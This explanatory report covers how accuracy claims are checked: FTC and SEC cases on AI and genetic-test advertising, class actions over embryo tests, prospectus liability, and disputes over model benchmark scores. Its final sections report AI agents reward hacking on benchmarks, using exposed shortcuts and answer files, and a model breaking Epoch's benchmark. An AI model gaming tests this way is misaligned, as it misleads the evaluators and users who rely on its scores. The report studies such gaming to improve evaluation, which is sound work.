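In 2024 the FTC brought two other cases about untested AI claims. It alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. IntelliVision had claimed that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images came from only about 100,000 people and that the company lacked evidence for the claim about bias.

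The FTC has since set aside another order from that year, which barred the company behind the writing assistant Rytr from offering a review-writing service because customers could use it to generate fake product reviews. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that the FTC did so in December 2025, with Rytr's consent, after concluding that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, who had also announced the Workado case, said that condemning a technology because of its potential misuse was inconsistent with the law. The two positions are compatible because the Workado case concerned the company's claims about its product, whereas the Rytr order concerned what customers could do with the product.

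On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that an AI company may deceive users if it secretly steers a model's answers toward ideological goals (FTC, 2026). President Trump had ordered the agency to issue such a statement and to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The main example was Colorado's AI law, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with earlier FTC work, which focused mostly on exaggerated claims about what AI could do.

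The proposal could nevertheless affect ordinary accuracy claims. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) reports that the proposal uses AI companies' own marketing as evidence that they promise the most reliable answer possible within technical limits. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that promises reliability based on a benchmark. But Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the FTC proposed that hallucinations, meaning false statements a model produces unintentionally, do not raise Section 5 concerns by themselves. A developer would therefore face less legal risk from its model's unintentional errors than from advertising an error rate it had never measured.

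Critics questioned how well the proposal fits the statute. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* called the proposal's theory of deception fairly aggressive and found no meaningful argument for overriding state law. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) pointed out that the FTC would still have to prove a material misrepresentation likely to mislead reasonable customers. Comments closed on July 31, and the statement appears to have remained a proposal in early December.

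The FTC also continued to bring cases over health advertising in 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* describes an action against TruHeight, which promised parents that its supplements would help their children grow taller. The case concerned the company's evidence and customer reviews. In the same year, Nucleus was selling height predictions for embryos.

### Calls for action on embryo screening

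In 2021, well before the Nucleus campaign, a group of geneticists, economists and bioethicists urged the FTC to define adequate evidence and disclosure for embryo scores. Some of them had helped build the best-known score for education. As a precedent, they cited the FTC's actions in the 1990s and 2000s against IVF clinics that gave misleading pregnancy rates.

They calculated that, among ten unrelated people, the person with the highest education score can expect 1.55 more years of schooling than a person picked at random. The expected gain from choosing among ten embryos of one European couple, after allowing for a changed environment, is 0.53 years, about a third as much. For embryos of African ancestry, it is 0.23 years. The result for any one child could range from 3.2 years less schooling to 4.2 years more. A company could therefore quote sound research on unrelated people and still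 triple the apparent benefit to parents.

The group wanted companies to emphasize absolute risk and never present a relative reduction alone. Nucleus later advertised a reduction of more than 50% in the risk of common diseases.

In 2024, legal scholars argued that advertising slogans such as "choose your healthiest embryo" exploit people's ideas of what good parents do, and that such marketing raises distinctive problems for the law on deception and informed consent. Such appeals matter for the test of materiality because a parent who feels a duty to choose the healthiest embryo may buy a score even if its expected benefit is small.

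The FTC has not publicly announced a case against any seller of embryo scores. It could still be investigating one, because the agency said in its 1984 statement that it would rarely disclose such inquiries before they ended. If the National Advertising Division referred Nucleus to the FTC, the agency would judge the advertisements for itself. In Live Science (2026), Martschenko and Trejo complained that misleading advertising of embryo scores has few repercussions. The conservative Heritage Foundation's report *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* likewise describes federal oversight as fragmented and inadequate.

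### Why few sellers have reason to fear the FTC

Section 5 cases come late. CRI had been selling tests for about six years when the FTC sued it, and the FTC acted against Workado about 18 months after the company's website carried the claim about blogs and Wikipedia. AI companies can replace a product several times in that period.

The cases are also rare. When the FTC published its lessons for genetic testing companies in January 2024, it drew on only three cases from the previous decade. The third, against Vitagene, was about privacy and data security. The AI accuracy cases described here involved small companies, not the developers of the leading models. It is easy for the FTC to bring a case against a small company that has done no testing. A large developer could respond with hundreds of pages of results and its own experts, and the FTC would have to show that they did not support the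 claim.

A company's financial risk is small at first because the FTC usually cannot fine it for a first violation of Section 5, which is why CRI's penalty came under California law. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also took away the agency's quickest way to get refunds for customers. The FTC can seek fines when a company violates an existing order. The maximum fine for one violation of Workado's order is about nine times what a couple pays Nucleus for embryo scores, although fines for many violations could add up to a large sum.

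All three companies settled, so no judge weighed the evidence against them. The settlements bind only the companies that signed them and don't tell other sellers how much proof would have been enough. A seller with no relevant test of its detector can easily see that it has too little, but a seller that has tested its embryo score in a sibling study will find it hard to know whether that is sufficient.

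### The case against demanding too much proof

Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from GeneLink's order. She accepted that the company was liable but considered the requirement of two trials unduly high. She feared that other advertisers would treat it as a general rule and drop claims for which they had adequate evidence, depriving consumers of useful information. According to NutraIngredients-USA, the supplement industry's association agreed, arguing that drugs need randomized trials because of their side effects but that such trials are inappropriate for supplements with a history of safe use.

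The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues more broadly that strict standards can restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. Its example is health advertising for breakfast cereals, which prompted competitors to follow and taught the public about nutrition. Allowing the health claim on less than perfect evidence made sense because it did a great deal of good and would have done little harm if false.

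Ramirez and Brill replied that safe products can still do harm. A customer who trusts a useless supplement pays a premium for it and may neglect diet or effective treatment. Promising early evidence can also be wrong. Observational and laboratory studies had suggested that selenium and vitamin E might prevent prostate cancer, but a trial in more than 35,000 men contradicted them, and later data linked vitamin E to more cases of the disease.

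They also denied that two trials had become a general rule. Other FTC orders required one trial, or only competent and reliable scientific evidence. A suitably qualified claim may rest on observational studies if a trial would be very difficult and costly, experts generally consider such studies adequate, and no stronger evidence contradicts them.

This exception is probably the best defense for sellers of embryo scores. A trial would be difficult and costly, and no stronger evidence contradicts the sibling studies on disease risk. The defense is weakest on expert opinion, because the FTC could cite the four medical societies that have advised against clinical use.

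The objection about lost information has some merit for disease scores. If Herasight's accuracy figures are right, a rule requiring trials would prevent the company for decades from advertising a real reduction in diabetes risk. The company could still be allowed to say that models based on adult siblings predict that reduction for couples of European ancestry, and that nobody has confirmed it in children born after screening. That wording would deprive parents of very little information, though it might reduce the company's sales.

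The objection is much weaker for a product like Workado's. Testing the detector on ordinary writing would have taken perhaps an afternoon, so requiring it would hardly have discouraged an honest seller from making a true claim.

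## Lawsuits by test buyers and cases brought for AI investors

State consumer laws let buyers sue over advertising they believe was false without waiting for the FTC, and in a class action a few buyers sue on behalf of everyone who bought the product. No parent appears to have brought such a suit over a polygenic embryo score. The lawsuit that accompanied Nucleus Genomics' 2025 subway campaign was brought by a competitor.

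Since September 2024, however, IVF patients have sued at least eight sellers of PGT-A, the chromosome test. These companies advertise to the same patients as sellers of polygenic scores, test the same few cells and make similar promises about accuracy and healthy babies, although PGT-A does not predict diabetes or IQ. Genomic Prediction, one of the defendants, has sold both kinds of test, but the plaintiffs in *Anderson v. Genomic Prediction, Inc* (2026) challenge its advertising of PGT-A. These suits are therefore the best available guide to how a court would treat a parent who sued over a polygenic score.

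### An accuracy of 97% to 99%

The advertised figures range from 97% to more than 99%. Patients object to a 97% figure in *Weinberg v. CooperGenomics, Inc* (2024), and to one of 97% to 98% in the suit that Truth in Advertising's *Cruz et al. v. Progenesis, Inc* summarizes. Genomic Prediction advertised 98% to 99%, and Natera more than 99%. The sellers also promised more pregnancies and fewer miscarriages. According to the plaintiffs, the share of IVF cycles using PGT-A rose from 13% in 2014 to about 40% in 2021, and the industry now takes in $300 million to $400 million a year.

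A figure of 98% could describe analytic validity, which is how often a laboratory correctly counts the chromosomes in the cells it receives. Patients want to know whether the embryo can become a healthy child. Even a correct count may not show this, because cells within one embryo do not always have the same chromosomes and the laboratory receives only cells from the future placenta.

The plaintiffs rely partly on studies that retested embryos. In a 2016 study of 11 embryos first reported as abnormal, six came back normal or possibly normal. In another study that year, researchers took new samples from 37 "abnormal" embryos and found that a third were normal. These results are hard to reconcile with 98% accuracy for the whole embryo. If 40% of embryos are abnormal and the test misclassifies 2% of normal embryos and 2% of abnormal ones, only about 3% of its "abnormal" results should be wrong.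 For a third to be wrong at that error rate, only about 4% of embryos could be abnormal, far fewer than IVF clinics usually find.

A seller's experts would exploit weaknesses in the studies. The samples were small, so the true share for the "six of 11" result could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%. The retested embryos may have been unusual, and two samples from a mixed embryo can differ even when the laboratory reads both correctly.

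The evidence on births is stronger. In a randomized trial published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021, about 77% of women assigned to PGT-A had a live birth, compared with 82% of those who had conventional IVF. The participants had a good chance of success, so the trial does not settle whether the test helps older women, who have more abnormal embryos.

Sellers can also make the test look better by counting births per transfer, which leaves out women who have no embryo left to transfer after testing. In one trial of women aged 38 to 41, that was 32% of the tested group. If half of the other 68% gave birth after their first transfer, the seller could advertise a 50% success rate, even though only 34 of every 100 women who started had a baby. An untested group in which every woman had a transfer and 40% gave birth would have done better.

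The plaintiffs want their money back, plus statutory and other damages, according to their lawyers at Berger Montague. They do not ask for compensation for lost embryos. One woman paid Natera $700 and another paid $2,250, sums too small to justify a lawsuit unless many buyers join it.

### Five courts, four answers

Judges have so far ruled on whether the suits may continue, and none has decided whether the advertising was false.

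| Seller | Court and date | Result | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natera | Northern California, August 2025 | Dismissed, with permission to amend | When and where did the buyers see the claims? |
| Ovation Fertility | Delaware, September 2025 | Dismissed | Did the test fail these particular buyers? |
| Reproductive Genetic Innovations | Northern Illinois, February 2026 | Most claims go forward | Did the buyer describe the alleged fraud in enough detail? |
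| Igenomix and Vitrolife | Southern Florida, 2026 | Magistrate judge recommends partial arbitration | Did the buyers agree to arbitrate? |
| CCRM | Colorado, June 2026 | Dismissed, reconsideration sought | Did the test fail these particular buyers? |

The California buyers in *Petersen v. Natera, Inc* (2025) failed for a reason they could perhaps fix. Plaintiffs who allege fraud in federal court must describe it specifically, and Judge Jon Tigar found that the two women had not said when or where they saw Natera's claims. They bought the test in November 2022 but quoted the company's website from October 2024, and some of their scientific sources also appeared after they had paid. Buyers therefore need to keep a copy of the advertisement, which few people think to do.

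Judge Tigar also addressed three arguments that a seller of embryo scores would probably make. Natera asked him to dismiss the suit because some studies supported its claims, but he declined to settle the scientific dispute so early and noted that the same studies contained caveats. He was not persuaded by a precedent that protects scientific conclusions on unsettled questions, and other courts have declined to extend that precedent to commercial advertising. For most of the claims, he also rejected the argument that a company need only inform the doctor who orders the test.

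Michigan's consumer law exempts transactions that a regulator has specifically authorized, and the judge concluded that this exemption would apply if Natera held federal laboratory certification under CLIA. Certification could therefore protect a laboratory from a consumer-law claim by a Michigan customer who says its results predict nothing, even though CLIA does not cover whether results are predictive.

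In Illinois, Noelia Donamaria gave the details that the California buyers lacked. The company she sued had advertised 98% accuracy and a 20% improvement in pregnancy rates. She said she had seen the claims before paying about $6,000 for tests in October 2022 and July 2023, and her complaint included screenshots and links. In *Donamaria v. Reproductive Genetic Innovations, Inc* (2026), Judge Robert Gettleman let her claims of consumer fraud, common-law fraud and breach of implied warranty continue. He dismissed one claim because it allowed only an order against future conduct, and she had not said she would buy the test again.

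At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling does not mean that the 98% figure was false. It lets her lawyers demand the company's internal documents, which could show what evidence the company had when it advertised. An insurer might not pay to defend such a suit. Bloomberg Law's *Berkshire Insurer Wins Bid Over IVF Testing Class Suit Coverage* (2026) reports that a judge released an insurer from covering Reproductive Genetics Institute in a class action over advertising for an IVF test.

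Other buyers may never get a judge's ruling on the merits, because an embryo-screening company can put an arbitration clause in its terms. Igenomix's customers signed a consent form with such a clause. According to the plaintiffs in *M. M., et al. v. Vitrolife, Inc., et al* (2026), the same form repeated the claim of 98% accuracy. They argued that the clause did not cover advertising they had seen before the test, but the magistrate judge recommended sending part of the case to arbitration. In 2016, an appeals court upheld 23andMe's arbitration clause in a case brought by customers who sued after the FDA's 2013 order.

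### Proving that a discarded embryo was healthy

The Colorado ruling is the most serious obstacle to a suit over polygenic scores. Three women sued the fertility company CCRM, which had advertised its tests as 95% to 98% accurate. In *Tyman v. CCRM Parent Holdings, Inc* (2026), Judge S. Kato Crews dismissed the case because none alleged that her own test was inaccurate or that she had miscarried or failed to become pregnant. A plaintiff must have been personally injured in some way to have standing in federal court. Bloomberg Law's *Ovation Fertility Defeats Deceptive Genetic Test Marketing Suit* (2025) reported that the Delaware judge had dismissed the Ovation suit for the same reason.

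Buyers can rarely show that their own result was wrong. Clinics usually do not transfer embryos reported as abnormal, and patients often discard them. *IVF Patients Sue Providers of the Controversial PGT-A Test* (Ducharme, 2025) covers patients who say they discarded embryos because of the test. Once an embryo is discarded, nobody can find out whether it would have become a child. If it is still frozen, a second biopsy may damage it, and a different result would not show which of the two was right. A miscarriage after a "normal" result proves little, because such embryos can fail for other reasons. The clearest proof would be a healthy baby from an "abnormal" embryo, but that requires a clinic willing to transfer it.

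The Colorado plaintiffs asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the ruling set a burden "scientifically and practically impossible to satisfy" (Mealey's, *Women Ask Judge To Reconsider Order Dismissing Suit Alleging Faulty Embryo Tests*, 2026). CCRM opposed the request in August (Mealey's, *Company Urges Court To Reject Bid To Revive PGT-A False Advertising Class*, 2026).

The judge's rule sensibly stops a satisfied customer from suing just because a product may have failed somebody else, but it works badly when the product is information. Suppose a laboratory charged $3,000 for a test and secretly produced each result by tossing a coin. Many customers would get the right answer by luck, but the laboratory would have cheated all of them, because none of them received the test they paid for. The Colorado plaintiffs argued similarly that they had not received what they paid for. Judge Crews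 replied that they needed facts showing that their own tests had fallen short.

Buyers of a polygenic score would find that requirement even harder to meet, because the score only states a probability. In the earlier example of type 2 diabetes, screening lowers an average couple's risk from 19.9% to 14.2%. A diagnosis at age 45 would therefore be only 1.4 times as likely if the score were worthless as if it worked as advertised. Researchers would need to follow about 700 screened and 700 unscreened children for most of their lives to tell which was true.

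A parent would probably do better under the Illinois approach, which focuses on the advertisement and the price. A Nucleus customer who saved the company's promise to cut the risk of common diseases by more than 50%, and paid about $6,000 because of it, could describe the alleged fraud in as much detail as Donamaria did. She would still have to prove later that the promise was false or misleading. Parents could also try state courts, because the standing rule that ended the Colorado case applies only in federal court.

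Courts can judge a claim more easily when the outcome is known within months. A New York couple who wanted a girl sued their clinic after a sonogram showed a boy, and in March 2026 a judge sent their fraud and malpractice claims to trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Fertility Clinic Sex-Selection Fraud Case Must Go to Trial* (2026). Prenatal tests are also easier to check, because doctors can examine the fetus or the newborn. Bloomberg Law's *Natera Gets First Nod for $8.25 Million Prenatal Test Settlement* (2025) reported that Judge Tigar gave initial approval to a settlement over the advertised accuracy of Natera's prenatal tests in August 2025, three days after he dismissed the PGT-A suit.

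### Apple's missing Siri features

The best-known consumer suit over advertised AI is about features that Apple delayed. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of its Siri assistant that would draw on a user's messages, calendar and other personal information. It promoted these abilities in iPhone 16 advertisements, then said in March 2025 that they would take longer than expected and withdrew a television commercial. That month, buyers filed a proposed class action in federal court in San Jose, saying they had bought phones, or paid more for them, because of features that did not exist.

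Every one of these buyers could check the phone and find the advertised features missing, and the same was true for every other customer, so they did not face the Colorado problem. They still had to put a dollar value on the missing features. A person who bought the phone for its camera lost little, while someone who replaced a working phone to get the new Siri lost more. Apple could also point out that it had said the features would come later and had delivered other AI functions in the meantime.

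As in the National Advertising Division's case against Apple, nobody had to measure how well the assistant worked. Shareholders filed their own suit in June 2025, alleging that Apple had misled them about how long work on the assistant would take.

### The SEC's AI-washing cases

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, pursues companies that mislead investors. It calls false or exaggerated claims about the use of AI "AI washing."

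The SEC announced its first settlements over AI claims in March 2024, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". According to the SEC, Delphia had not built the system it described. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

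The SEC could challenge Delphia's claim of predictive power without testing any predictions. It only had to show that the company had not used the data as it said. SEC rules also require an adviser to have a reasonable basis for believing it can substantiate its factual claims if the agency asks, much as the FTC requires evidence before an advertisement runs.

The next two cases concerned work that people did behind the scenes. Presto Automation, then listed on Nasdaq, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had implied it owned technology that another company supplied. Presto also said the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, although most orders needed human help. The company settled without a fine, partly because of its poor finances.

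In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought cases against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They accused him of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers did it by hand. Prosecutors said the app's true automation rate was effectively zero.

Presto's and Nate's customers may not have cared who did the work, as long as their food or shoes arrived. Investors cared because software can serve many more customers at little extra cost, while a call center has to hire more people. The false statement was also about something the company could count, since payroll records and order logs show whether people or software did the work. Investigators can demand those documents.

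A claim that a model leads its rivals in coding would be harder to attack in this way. If the developer ran the benchmark and reported the score correctly, its records would support the number. The SEC would have to argue that the developer left out something investors needed to know, such as that its test setup raised the score.

### What a prospectus adds

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC, including a prospectus that describes the business and its risks to investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

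They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, and usually do not have to show that they read the document. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company itself cannot. The basic measure of loss is simple:

loss per share = price paid, up to the offering price − price at sale, or value when the suit began

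If investors bought at $100 and sold at $70 before suing, they could claim up to $30 a share. The company can reduce this by proving that part of the fall had another cause. An IVF patient has no comparable market price for measuring how much less an unreliable test is worth than a reliable one.

Statements about technology can support such a suit. Investors in Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, alleged that it falsely claimed to make higher-quality DNA at lower cost than its competitors. In *Peters v. Twist Bioscience Corporation* (2025), a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. The surviving claims include one under Section 11 and one under the general securities fraud law, according to BFA (2025), the investors' law firm. To win the fraud claim, the investors must prove that the defendants knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether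 they were true.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which the company can meet through either observed or expected progress. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

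That sentence contains a forecast and a statement about the present, and the law treats them differently. A forecast is not unlawful merely because it turns out wrong, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion in a registration statement can create liability if the company did not sincerely hold it or made it misleading by omitting facts about its basis. A 1995 law that protects many corporate forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. The statement about the present is easier to check. If internal measurements had already shown current models crossing the threshold, investors could argue that the filing misdescribed the company's evidence. Nothing in the filing suggests this happened.

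By the same reasoning, a company that warns that its model might cause a serious security incident could mislead investors if such an incident has already occurred. Liability under Section 11 depends on the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so a company has a strong reason to correct its drafts before then.

This liability may encourage developers to describe risks at length and say less about capabilities, because investors rarely sue over a danger that the company disclosed. Section 11 also protects only people who bought shares. A hospital that buys access to Claude because of a false claim in the prospectus cannot sue under Section 11, even if it loses money. It would have to rely on its contract or on fraud law.

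## Benchmark scores at model launches and the outsiders who rerun them

Courts and regulators rarely examine the benchmark scores that developers publish when they launch a model. Leaderboard operators, research groups and government institutes do most of the checking by running tests themselves. Two disputes in 2025, over Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3, exposed weaknesses in that system and led some testers to change their rules.

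### Llama 4's two versions

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. Meta promoted the high ranking of one of them, Maverick, on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena (since renamed Arena). Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

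The votes had gone to a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for conversation. Users who downloaded the released model noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen on the leaderboard. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized versions and that Meta had used the correct name. But Meta did not say that the ranking excluded the model people could download.

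LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head battles for public review. It also added the downloadable version of Meta's model to the leaderboard, where several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outperformed it. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said Meta should have made the customization clearer and promised to update its own policies. Meta defended the experimental model as one of many variants it tries.

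A launch announcement that cites a ranking arguably implies that the product on offer earned that ranking. If so, the word "experimental" in a model's name would be a weak defense under the FTC's rule on fine print.

The leaderboard's rules now address this case. Under a policy dated April 30, Arena (2026) requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it submits before launch is identical to the one it will release. Arena first lists the score as preliminary, and the developer must release the model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until Arena can retest it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires at least 30 days of access to the model. Removal is the strongest penalty a leaderboard can impose, and it matters only to developers who value the ranking.

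### OpenAI's o3 and the benchmark OpenAI had paid for

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

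In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, 15 points below the score OpenAI had reported. Epoch used 290 problems, while OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180. The gap has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. OpenAI staff said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use, so the two tests used different models.

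OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score, obtained with less computation, that was close to Epoch's 10%, but most people remembered the higher score.

The main lasting change was that Epoch began to disclose what OpenAI could see and set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had memorized solutions should do worse on those 50 than on the rest, but this comparison can detect only a large difference. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap between its scores on the 50 and on 250 others would have to be about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant.

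### Leaked questions and practice on the test

The concern about FrontierMath was contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. Fernandez-Llorca (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, lists it among the recurring faults in about 100 studies of benchmarking, along with poor documentation, misaligned incentives and gaming of results. If L is the share of questions that leaked, p is the model's real success rate and the model gets every leaked question right, then

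reported score = L + (1 − L) × p

If a model's real success rate is 60%, a leak of 10% of the questions into its training data raises its score to 64%. Those 4 extra points could reverse the order of many models on a launch chart. Contamination can happen without intent to cheat, because developers collect training text from the same internet where people post and discuss test questions.

A developer can also train on material that resembles the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, where developers can collect the requests that visitors send to their models. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an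 automated test that closely tracks Arena rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks improved little.

The experiment shows that Arena data can raise an Arena-style score without making a model much better in general, but not that Google or OpenAI used the data this way. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and disclosed this.

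### The best of 27 variants

Developers often finish training with several versions of a model. If they can test all of them privately and publish only the best score, that score will tend to be too high. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on Arena before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found that only some developers appeared to know they could test several variants privately. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later stated that all developers could test multiple variants before release.

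Arena scores have sampling error too, because they depend on who happens to vote. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The published score, which is the highest of the 27, would then exceed the true score by 2.0σ on average. The arithmetic is the same as for picking the top-scoring embryo, except that none of the variants is really better than the others.

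To see how much this could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so σ was roughly 11. The table shows the expected inflation at that σ and at a σ of 5, which is typical after about 3,000 votes.

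| Identical variants tested | Best score above true score, in standard deviations | In points, if σ = 11 | In points, if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

Arena calculates its ratings with a formula similar to the one used in chess. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, a small difference in quality that can still move a model several places in a crowded ranking.

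The last figure in the table matches LMArena's estimate in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues gave much larger but inconsistent estimates from a simulation. They reported about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. The objection is fair, because the expected gain is proportional to σ. For identical variants, LMArena's estimate is more believable.

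LMArena also argued that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. If the operator pools old and new votes, an error of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls below 3 points after another 9,000. But the error is largest on launch day, when the developer announces the ranking and journalists report it.

Real variants also differ from one another. Singh and colleagues submitted two candidates for release of a larger Cohere model, and the two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. Picking the better one may yield a real and lasting advantage, which LMArena would count as an improvement to the model. Voters do like its answers more, but as Llama 4 showed, that may be weak evidence of how well the model handles other work.

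Nobody outside the companies can say how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of its private variants. They recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Under the later rule that the tested and released models must be identical, a developer can still use scores to choose which of many variants to release.

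### Settings that raise a score

Developers usually test a model with the settings that suit it best, while outside testers often use the same settings for every model. A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this choice can change a score. In this benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

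*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) argued that the official test made OpenAI's models look worse than they were. The test software, or harness, discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarize the older material. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI said its own products use these settings.

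ARC Prize chose a plain harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it with and without this harness on games that are not public, and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
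| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These results support OpenAI's claim that the settings matter, and they come from an organization with no obvious reason to favor OpenAI. With OpenAI's settings, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Many news reports then compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the older model's score came from the standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same mistake. When both models used the standard harness, the newer one led by 55 points, so about 37 points of the reported 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

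ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores, which is probably the best solution. Companies that use the model through OpenAI's own software can expect results closer to the higher score, while those that use their own software may get the lower one if that software discards the model's reasoning.

### Agents that find a shortcut

Even if a benchmark's questions are good, an agent that can search the web, open files and run programs may get a high score without doing the intended task, for example by opening a file that contains the answers. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argued in July that designers must therefore validate the whole test protocol, meaning the environment the agent works in, the information it can reach, the scoring rule and the evidence that the agent earned its score as intended.

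Their method, HackDetect, looks for three steps in the record of a test run. The test must have exposed a shortcut, the agent must have used it, and the grader must have given credit for the result. An agent that opens a file of answers but does not use them has not inflated its score. When a comparable run without the shortcut exists, the inflation is

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

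Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking (earning a score in unintended ways) in 67.0% of the runs on one science benchmark and in 66.7% of the tasks on another, AutoLab. Where they could compare scores, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks.

One AutoLab task required an efficient method of sorting numbers using a fixed sequence of comparisons. The best known solution, which uses 60 comparisons, was already public. The agent submitted it, showing no sign of having searched for a method itself, and the grader gave it full marks. Looking up a known solution is good engineering, so the agent did nothing wrong in practice. But the score is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence that the model can discover new algorithms.

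The high percentages come from particular benchmarks and do not measure the share of all benchmark scores that are false. HackDetect also relies on a language model to judge the evidence, although further checks compare its judgements with the original records. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, which develops its own models. The problem also occurs outside their sample. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch's own board-game benchmark.

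### Rerunning a developer's score

Outside testers use private questions to make leaks less likely and uniform settings to make models easier to compare. They can also read the records of an agent's work to see how it got its score. Epoch AI publishes the settings it uses. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for business customers, runs the tests in its index itself and has said that it sometimes uses accounts that developers cannot identify. These accounts make it harder for a developer to give the tester a better model than other customers get.

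Government institutes can build tests that companies have not seen. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models could break into a simulated corporate network. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, which shows that the tests can tell weak models from strong ones.

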